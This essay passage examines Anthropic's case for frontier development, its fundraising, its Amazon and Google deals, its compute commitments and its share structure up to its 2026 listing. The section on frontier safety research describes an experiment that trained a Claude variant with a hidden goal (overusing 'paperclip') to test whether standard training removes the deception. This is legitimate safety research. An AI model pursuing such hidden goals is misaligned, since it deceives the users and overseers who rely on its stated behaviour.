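Even if all four claims are true, raising the money could make the world less safe if the new lab did more harm by speeding up the race than good through its research. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and called the choice a balancing act. It wrote that it had to make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It promised to publish commitments about when it would build more capable models, but had not yet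 done so as of March 2023.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Anthropic based its forecast on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and computing increase. Several of its founders had worked these out in 2019. The computing used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to continue the increases. Anthropic added that its own work might have biased it, and that almost everyone who had made similarly grand claims about their own work had been wrong.

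The forecast of rapid progress has held up well. Kahn reported that by December 2025 Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's code, with human developers checking and editing it.

But progress might have been slower without Anthropic's founders, who had helped to discover the scaling laws and had led the work on GPT-3. Critics argue that Google, which had invented the design behind GPT-3, didn't invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT appeared, so a more cautious team at OpenAI might have delayed the race by years. This is hard to test, and it is mainly a criticism of what the founders did at OpenAI. By the time Anthropic was asking for billions, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and Google was trying to catch up. Neither would have stopped because a small competitor ran out of money. Tallinn similarly says of his own investment that well-known AI founders have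 no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, someone else would have owned the shares.

This defence was stronger when Anthropic was small. By 2026 it was one of the few companies setting the pace of AI development, and it could no longer assume that the field would advance just as fast without it. Each leading lab can truthfully say that the others would continue if it stopped, but they could slow down together.

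Amodei also sees benefits in faster progress. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and within four years a breakthrough had raised the cure rate from 50% to 95%. He told the publication Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

### What safety research needs a frontier model for

Anthropic gave several reasons for studying the largest models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In constitutional AI, for example, developers train a model on a written set of principles, which it must understand well enough to judge its own answers. Researchers must also learn how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on such models could produce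 convincing evidence of the danger.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment of this kind from July 2023. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was working on a version of Claude that would lie, with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the usual training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, to see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that this training might remove it. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, because a researcher might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

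An ordinary customer couldn't run this experiment, because customers can't inspect a model's internal workings or retrain it. They can only ask it questions and record the answers, which is enough to find out whether it will explain how to make a weapon. A developer can give outsiders deeper access, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Researchers can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and inspect or retrain it without anyone's permission. A university with enough computing power could repeat Hubinger's experiment on one.

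Outside researchers lack early access to the most capable models. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research for about a year before releasing it publicly. In April 2026 it gave a model called Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so other researchers had to wait again. Free models eventually reach the same level of ability, though. By late 2025 several Chinese companies were offering free models that wrote code well, and researchers could use them to study many of the methods that only leading labs could study in 2022.

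The case for working at the frontier depends on how suddenly new dangers appear. If they develop gradually, experiments on last year's models will give useful warning, and a lab can do valuable work with much less money. Anthropic believes that large models sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably. If so, a researcher with an older model could miss a danger until the public was already using a newer model that had it.

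Having a frontier model also doesn't guarantee that a lab will use it for safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. At that share, safety work would have received about $350 million of the $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. This estimate is rough because the week may not have been typical, but it is nearly three times what Anthropic raised from its first investors in 2021. A large lab can outspend a dedicated safety lab with a small part of its budget, but it also spends far more on other research, much of which presumably makes models more capable.

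### The 2023 pitch deck and the cost of keeping up

In April 2023, a month after *Core views* appeared, the news site TechCrunch obtained a presentation Anthropic was showing to investors. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years, about seven times what it had raised in its first two rounds. It planned to enter more than a dozen industries and to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months on a model called "Claude-Next", which would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the time.

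The model would need about ten trillion trillion (10^25) calculations. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* compares this with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which could do 1.1 billion billion calculations a second. Frontier would have needed about 105 days at its peak speed. Anthropic planned to use tens of thousands of graphics chips. Such a large project quickly came to seem ordinary. A year later, California legislators proposed a safety law that would have applied only to models trained with more than ten times as much computing.

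Anthropic was right that frontier models would be expensive. It lost about $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and by September 2026 it planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Amodei had mocked competitors' infrastructure deals, asking Kahn, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" and adding that some people were trying.

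Anthropic may not have needed as much of investors' money as it raised. By mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion but had used only about $9.4 billion of it, less than twice what it had asked for in 2023. Customers had paid for most of its other spending.

Anthropic couldn't have known that sales would grow so fast, and suppliers are more willing to sign very large contracts with a company that has plenty of cash. The money it had used by then supports the claim that a frontier lab needs several billion dollars of outside capital. The unspent money protected the company against slower growth and could pay for much larger plans.

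As these sums grew, Amodei became less selective about investors. In 2021 the founders had accepted money from a small group because they trusted its motives. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would, with some reluctance, look for investors in the Gulf. He wrote that it was hard to run a company on the principle that "no bad person should ever profit from our success". He admitted that the prospect of future investments could give such investors some soft power over Anthropic, and said that the company should refuse if they asked for conditions. He later told The Economist that he still worried about American companies building data centres in the Gulf, but had fewer reservations about taking money from the region's "big sources of capital".

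### The forecast that nobody could catch up

Anthropic also told investors in the presentation that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Publicly, it argued that a safety-focused lab had to stay close to the frontier to study it. The forecast gave investors a financial reason to back the company, since a lab that nobody could catch would make a lot of money. It also made raising capital more urgent, because a lab that fell behind in those years would never recover.

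So far, the leading companies have kept catching up with one another. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex narrowly beat Anthropic's models on some software tests, and Google's Gemini 3 beat them on some coding and reasoning tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then put Anthropic back at the top of most rankings in late November. Mowshowitz thought that in 2026 users disliked several of Anthropic's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He thought that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, made Anthropic's models clearly the best again, at least until OpenAI released its next ones.

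These changes took months and involved models from the years that Anthropic had said would decide the race. Falling behind wasn't disastrous either, since Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch.

The forecast was about later generations of models, so the next few years could still prove it partly right. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the main competitors at the end of 2025 and were still competing a year later. A new company would need enormous sums to join them. But a lab already in the leading group appears able to fall behind for a few months and recover. If so, a short delay for safety would do a lab less harm than Anthropic's forecast implied.

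### Influence on companies and governments

Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the direction of the industry, according to Big Technology. He calls this a race to the top, in which competitors feel they have to follow Anthropic's example on safety.

Customers give competitors one reason to do so. Kahn reports that clients of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. A company that loses sales for this reason will try to make its own models harder to misuse. But the incentive is strongest where the customer bears the harm. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, but has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model would resist being switched off.

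Anthropic has also influenced other labs' safety policies. After it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. The British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. But Anthropic had been promoting the idea to officials in Britain and the United States, who might have taken less notice of a lab that didn't build leading models.

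Anthropic has not always used its influence to support stricter rules. It endorsed the California law that requires developers of powerful AI to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks. But in 2024 it had lobbied against parts of an earlier California bill that would have let the state enforce safety requirements before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were, while critics said it was protecting itself from regulation.

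Anthropic doesn't always win policy disputes. The Trump administration opposed state regulation of the kind Anthropic supported, and David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI policy, accused the company of exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that suited it. Amodei was not among the technology leaders who attended a White House dinner in September 2025.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

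A safety-focused lab could limit how much it worsens the AI race by building powerful models for research but letting other companies release theirs first. Several early supporters believed Anthropic had promised to do this.

Moskovitz described it as Anthropic's policy in an online comment that is no longer available. The writer Gwern Branwen gives a more detailed account, based on a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and might build models at or beyond the frontier, but would offer the public only its second-best models and wait for a competitor to release something better. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive who had also invested, came away with the same impression as Moskovitz.

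Anthropic's early behaviour was consistent with these accounts. It held back the first Claude, and wrote in *Core views* that it had started releasing the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models available. Since then it has regularly released models that advance the state of the art.

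Some Anthropic employees have said in conversation that holding back was never an explicit commitment, although it might have been a strategic priority for a while. Another employee, who joined in 2021, has rejected the broader charge that the company abandoned its purpose. Before joining, he wrote a list of things that would make him resign, and he added to it later. He says he would have left and spoken out if he agreed with the critics. Unlike them, he thinks commercial success can be part of a good safety strategy.

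The supporters' accounts agree, but they report what people understood in private conversations, and *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind. The evidence is stronger that Anthropic described its plans differently to different people. Branwen's version would have allowed Anthropic to build the model in the 2023 presentation and keep it for research. But Anthropic told investors that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", which they could hardly do unless Anthropic sold access to them.

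Money may explain the change. Within about five weeks of Branwen's conversation with Amodei, FTX had collapsed and Anthropic had lost its largest sympathetic investor. Venture capitalists and cloud companies wanted it to sell products, and customers prefer the best model they can get. But in the same five weeks, OpenAI started a public race by releasing ChatGPT, so holding back Claude would have done much less to prevent one. Amodei could have abandoned the policy for either reason. If his employees are right, he never considered it binding.

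Moskovitz had good reason to care whether Anthropic would hold back its best models. If it did, his investment would fund safety research with limited effects on competition; otherwise, it would help to build another competitor.

### How Anthropic makes the argument in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus contains the same argument, rewritten for stock market investors. The company defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and uses the term 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve this purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company".

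In 2023 Anthropic presented commercial success mainly as a way to pay for safety research. Its prospectus also presents the mission as a reason to expect commercial success. The founders call the mission a competitive advantage that helps attract talented staff, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a report by the Greek business news site newmoney. They list drifting from the mission under competitive pressure as a business risk, because it could damage the culture behind Anthropic's success. This gives shareholders a reason to support the mission only as long as it is good for business.

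In a draft prospectus described by Hindustan Times, Anthropic calls safety work resource-intensive, says its returns are unclear, and says the company has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Anthropic had more than $130 billion available at the time, so its safety budget depended far more on its priorities than on any shortage of money.

The idea that a company could get too far ahead to catch has also returned in a new form. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. If AI systems can speed up their own development enough, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and the ease with which labs caught up in 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the future. That would give investors a strong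 reason to provide more capital and Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down.

Yet in September 2026, shortly before the public filing, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. A researcher without a frontier lab would have struggled to get that response. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not other labs did the same, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

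## Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic: terms and dependence

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, or 28% together, according to the final prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A draft from earlier that week gave 14.7% and 13.7%, but Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, which diluted existing holders. Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in total. Both also sell AI models that compete with Claude (Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini).

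None of these shares has voting rights. Any power the two companies have over Anthropic therefore comes from the rest of their contracts, which cover loans, minimum purchases, sales fees and the conditions for later payments.

### What each company promised and what it paid

Google invested first, with a stake of about $300 million that became public in February 2023, seven months before Amazon promised up to $4 billion. Amazon paid $1.25 billion of that initially and the other $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon инвестира още 2,75 млрд. долара в AI стартъпа Anthropic*. In return, Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud, buy thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, and give Amazon and its customers preferred access to its technology, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*.

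A month after Amazon's announcement, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion, according to the timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round* reports that Amazon added $4 billion in November 2024, when it became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner", and that Google added more than $1 billion in January 2025.

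The deals of April 2026 were several times larger, and press reports describe Amazon's differently. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* lists $13 billion that Amazon had already invested, an option to invest another $20 billion, and up to $15 billion of financing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the same filing, puts Amazon's investment so far at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more promised. The two accounts agree if the $20 billion consisted of the $15 billion of financing and a $5 billion option that Amazon has since used. Amazon's quarterly report, as capefearadvisors reads it, does list a $5 billion option and a separate credit facility. On that reading, adding the $20 billion and the $15 billion counts the financing twice, and Amazon's total can't exceed $33 billion under the present agreements.

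Google had invested about $3 billion by October 2025 and about $23 billion just before the listing. The immediate payment from the April deal made up $10 billion of that roughly $20 billion increase, and the rest was presumably the first part of the $30 billion that depended on milestones. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the listing. According to NDTV Profit, any such purchase reduces the $20 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic could still sell to Google, so about $10 billion of the money promised in April seems to be left.

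| Date | Investor | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 (disclosed) | Google | no further sum reported | about $300 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | up to $4 billion | $4 billion by March 2024 |
| October 2023 | Google | up to $2 billion | about $2 billion by January 2025 |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | $4 billion by the end of 2025 |
| January 2025 | Google | more than $1 billion | about $1 billion by October 2025 |
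| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | about $10 billion by October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion | about $20 billion before the listing |
| November 2026, private sale | Google | counts towards April's $30 billion | about $10 billion |
| November 2026, private sale | Nvidia | no further sum reported | $10 billion |
| November 2026, private sale | Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC | no further sum reported | about $6 billion |

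Amazon took no part in the private sale. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports Nvidia's share of the sale.

### What $1 billion of notes became

Amazon put its first $8 billion into convertible notes. The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year Amazon invested, according to *Amazon-Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report.

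A $1 billion note converts into about 478 million shares at $2.09 each, which were worth $39.7 billion at the offer price of $83. At $5.05, the same sum buys 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion. An investor who paid $1 billion in the public offering got 12 million shares.

For each dollar Amazon invested at the lowest share price, Anthropic gave up about 40 times as many shares as for a dollar raised at the listing. That price for early capital looks high only because Anthropic succeeded. The company's revenue in 2023 was $41 million. A lender to a company that small can lose everything, though a note is somewhat safer than shares because creditors' claims come before shareholders' if the company fails.

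The gains are now large enough to affect the investors' accounts. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would hold about 3.48 billion shares at an average cost of a little over $5 each. Those shares were worth $289 billion at the offer price. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies between January and September 2026, and Anthropic accounted for most of that, as Lichtenberg reports. Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

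Amazon can't yet turn its Anthropic shares into cash because its agreement with the banks that ran the listing restricts sales for up to a year, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*. Amazon's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, and in December it sought to borrow $13 billion. Amazon has a strong interest in Anthropic's share price at least until the restrictions end.

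### Amazon's 12% cap

Converting all its notes would have given Amazon 23.6% of Anthropic, but its agreement lets it convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Anthropic disclosed before the listing that Amazon "has elected not to waive" this limit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

Yet Amazon holds 14.6%, and Lichtenberg reports both numbers without explaining how they fit together. The two percentages most likely use different totals. The 14.6% is Amazon's share of the roughly 13.3 billion shares that existed after the listing. A "fully diluted" count adds shares that don't exist yet, such as those that employees can claim or that notes can convert into. Dividing Anthropic's fully diluted value of roughly $1.5 trillion by $83 implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are less than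 11% of that, which is below the cap. Bloomberg calculated before the listing that Amazon held about 9% on a fully diluted basis. This explanation is inferred from the totals, though, and the contract may use another formula.

Amazon seems to hold the power to waive the cap. If so, the cap gives Anthropic little protection against Amazon increasing its stake, and Amazon kept the cap because it preferred a smaller formal stake. The cap also has little effect on Amazon's potential gains, since the unconverted notes rise in value along with the shares.

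### Spending that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Both minimums apply "regardless of actual usage". Together they total about four and a half times what the two companies have invested in Anthropic.

Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" clause in the Amazon contract. If Anthropic has bought only $80 billion of computing when the contract ends, it must still pay Amazon the remaining $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

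The Google figure kept rising while Anthropic prepared its listing. According to Mowshowitz, the Wall Street Journal found a figure of $111 billion in a confidential draft. It was $114.5 billion in the October filing and another $7 billion higher in the final prospectus. Microsoft's minimum rose from $31 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in October. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google-designed chips, which Google and other providers are to deliver from 2028 to 2031.

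Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon average nearly $28 billion a year over the contracts' terms. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year if it stays at that level, so these two contracts would take about 40% of its revenue. Anthropic can afford them at its present size but couldn't have on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and it signed the first of these long contracts only months after that year ended.

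Including its other suppliers, Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due within a year of September 2026. That slightly exceeds a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it doesn't include staff pay. Some of these bills might fall due more slowly than revenue grows, and the company has large cash reserves. But a year of flat sales would force it to start drawing on them, and several such years would be hard to survive without new investors or better terms.

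### Selling Claude through the investors' clouds

Many business customers buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives the share of sales made this way early on, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the annual revenue.

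| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through cloud marketplaces | Approximate marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The last two rows imply that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales grew quickly in dollars, but Anthropic's direct sales grew faster. This counts against the idea that Anthropic must become more dependent on the cloud companies as it grows, though one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

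Reuters calculated that the cloud companies received about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of marketplace sales. The rate may have risen since. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept at least 35 cents of each marketplace dollar. The actual rate is uncertain because other partners probably received some of the increase, but sales growth alone would be hard-pressed to explain an increase this large.

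When a customer buys through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's sales by billions of dollars. Anthropic answers that established accounting practice requires this method because Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service. Counting the fees as revenue makes the marketplaces look somewhat more valuable to Anthropic than they are, because that money goes back to the cloud companies.

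The cloud companies also collect much of the money that customers pay for Anthropic's services. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could interrupt its cash flow.

Anthropic also reveals commercial information to competitors when it sells Claude through their clouds. It acknowledges that its partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". If a bank paid $20 million a year for Claude through Google's cloud, Google would know the price and roughly how fast the bank's use was growing, and could offer it Gemini for $17 million. Google could also use the information to decide how hard to promote Claude or how much computing capacity to set aside for it. Anthropic adds that cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that helps them build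 competing products.

These warnings come from the risk factors section of a prospectus, which lists what might go wrong. They show that the cloud companies could do what is described, but include no example of one doing it. Anthropic also chose this arrangement because it generates a lot of Claude sales. The company told investors that no single organisation could easily match the reach of the three clouds' sales networks. Anthropic has its own contract with each marketplace customer, so it could contact those customers directly if one cloud stopped selling Claude.

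### Payments that depend on computing capacity

Amazon is to pay its remaining $15 billion in three instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on a computing milestone. Accounts differ on who must reach the milestones. NDTV Profit and Mint report that Anthropic must meet specified targets for computing capacity. capefearadvisors interprets Amazon's quarterly report to mean that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing.

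The difference matters for safety. Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous ability in a model and wants to stop training for six months. If the milestone requires Anthropic to take on a certain amount of capacity by a certain date, a pause could mean that the next $5 billion arrives late or not at all. If the milestone depends on Amazon finishing a data centre, Anthropic can pause and still receive the money on schedule. But it would then have to pay for new machines it can't fully use, so the pressure to resume training would come from the spending minimum instead.

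The facility also expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", a term that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes from Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026. The November listing would put the deadline in May 2029. A lab that expanded too slowly to reach its milestones by then would get no money from the facility.

Amazon has ordinary reasons to pay in instalments: it avoids handing over money before Anthropic can use it, and it has less to lose if the lab gets into trouble. But instalments tied to computing capacity reward a lab for growing. An investor could also tie them to safety, for instance by releasing $5 billion once outside testers had finished examining a model. The reported milestones in the Amazon and Google deals concern capacity or commercial results, not safety.

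A condition on an investment matters more when the lab badly needs the next payment. In November 2024, Amazon's new $4 billion investment was more than ten times Anthropic's revenue for the year, and a condition on it would have been very hard to ignore. By mid-2026, $5 billion was less than 4% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, so the company could give up an instalment to pause for safety without serious harm. The $231 billion in minimum payments Anthropic owes Google and Amazon is a much stronger reason to keep expanding.

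### Cash, chips or credit

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion, with $112.4 billion in cash and the rest in short-term investments. On these figures, the company appears not to have needed most of the money.

That argument looks stronger because of the date it uses. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, so about two-thirds of the total had arrived in the previous five months. Its operating losses were $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, about $11 billion in all, and Amazon and Google had invested about the same amount by the end of 2025. Without outside money on that scale, Anthropic would have had to shrink or close.

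Anthropic probably had to raise money from cloud companies in 2023, since Amazon's first commitment was nearly nine times the size of the $450 million round that Spark Capital led that May. By 2025 Anthropic had more choice. The venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in March, and Anthropic raised another $13 billion in September. The argument that a safety-focused lab had no alternative to strategic investors is therefore strongest for about two years from 2023 and weakens quickly after that.

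Anthropic's need for cash nearly disappeared in 2026. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, but Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the same months at positive $3.9 billion. The week before the listing, Amodei told the head of JPMorgan Chase that the company was "not super fussed" about when it went public. The accounts support his statement, though a chief executive has good reason to sound relaxed before a share sale.

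Chips were still scarce. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million Google AI chips and well over a gigawatt of computing capacity, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). By early 2026 Anthropic had long-term commitments of more than $417 billion, covering 3.5 gigawatts. By the end of September these had grown to about $900.9 billion, nearly seven times the cash it held in June.

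No lab could pay that from the cash it has. Suppliers sign such contracts because they expect the customer to earn the money later, and a large cash reserve makes a ten-year commitment more credible. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the grade that cautious lenders want, but with $131.7 billion in reserve it could miss its sales forecast and still make its contract payments for a while. The capital that Anthropic raised in 2026 therefore served mostly to make it more creditworthy.

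It's less clear that Anthropic had to sell shares to a supplier to get that supplier's chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Anthropic computing and bought its stock, which fits the idea, but *Amazon-Aktie* reports that the three account for only 31% of Anthropic's commitments, and the minimums above give the same result. In the draft that The Wall Street Journal saw, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips and weren't among the buyers in the private sale. By 2026, Anthropic could therefore get very large amounts of computing from companies with no known stake of any size in it. It probably couldn't have done so in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million.

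### Whether several suppliers limit the power of each

Anthropic responds to worries about dependence by saying that it doesn't rely on any one company. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which it calls a "multi-platform approach". It used Google's chips even after its first deal with Amazon, and it has also partnered with Microsoft and Nvidia since November 2025.

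The contracts partly support this. Google's minimum is about 13% of all Anthropic's commitments, Amazon's 12% and Microsoft's 5%. When Anthropic signed the April 2026 deal, it still called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", yet it has promised Google more money over a shorter time. OpenAI had no such choice in 2019, when it accepted Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Amazon knows that Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere if Amazon raised its prices for new capacity.

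Anthropic is in a worse position with machines it already uses. Each family of chips needs its own software, so engineers have to adapt a model before it runs well on another kind. Anthropic can fund that work, but it would have more trouble finding a free gigawatt of capacity, because other customers have already reserved most of what exists. Until it found one, it would have to turn customers away or stop research. While chips are scarce, a second supplier protects Anthropic much better against high prices than against a sudden loss of capacity.

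Anthropic's suppliers are also less independent than the separate contracts suggest. Anthropic gets Google's chips through other companies as well as through Google's own cloud, and the smaller clouds depend on Nvidia. Several suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that in a shortage the cloud providers may prioritise themselves or other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

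Owning part of Anthropic gives both cloud companies a reason to treat it well, but Amazon's reason is stronger. At the offer price, Amazon's shares and notes were worth about 10% of its own market value. Amazon has also built a group of data centres, called Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, and would struggle to fill them quickly if Anthropic left. Withholding chips from Claude to help Amazon's own model, Nova, would cost Amazon far more than Nova could plausibly earn in the near future. Google has the larger supply contract with Anthropic, but its stake was worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value, and its Gemini models compete with Claude for many of the same business customers.

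Having several suppliers does not reduce the pressure on Anthropic to grow. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia compete for its orders, but all of them earn more when it buys more computing, and each new cloud contract can add another minimum payment. If Anthropic decided to use a third less computing for a year, it could bargain with each supplier about future orders, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft the full minimums it has already agreed to.

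## Who controls Anthropic: voting rights, the trust and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares don't let them vote for directors. Seven founders own less than half as much but control most shareholder votes. A trust whose members own no shares chooses most of the board. Anthropic says in its prospectus that this structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

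### What a public benefit corporation can do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by its conduct.

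Anthropic's directors can delay a model's release to protect other people, even if shareholders never recover the lost earnings. Suppose testers find that a finished model, which would earn $5 billion in its first six months, could help someone attack a power grid. The directors of an ordinary company could also delay the release, but they would have to defend the delay as good for shareholders in the end, perhaps because it avoided lawsuits. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

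Axios expected some investors to value the stock lower for this reason. Any such discount didn't stop the shares from rising 38% on their first day.

The law lets directors put safety first, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each of the three interests they must balance. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to balance them, but members of the public can't. A board that cared only about profit could therefore describe almost any decision as balanced. The legal form protects the mission only if the directors want to use it, so who chooses the directors matters a great deal.

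### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains the role of each share class.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
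| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its 1.94 billion shares to pension funds, the funds could vote them. Amazon can therefore sell its stake at the full price of voting shares, although it can never vote the shares itself. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft also took stock without votes.

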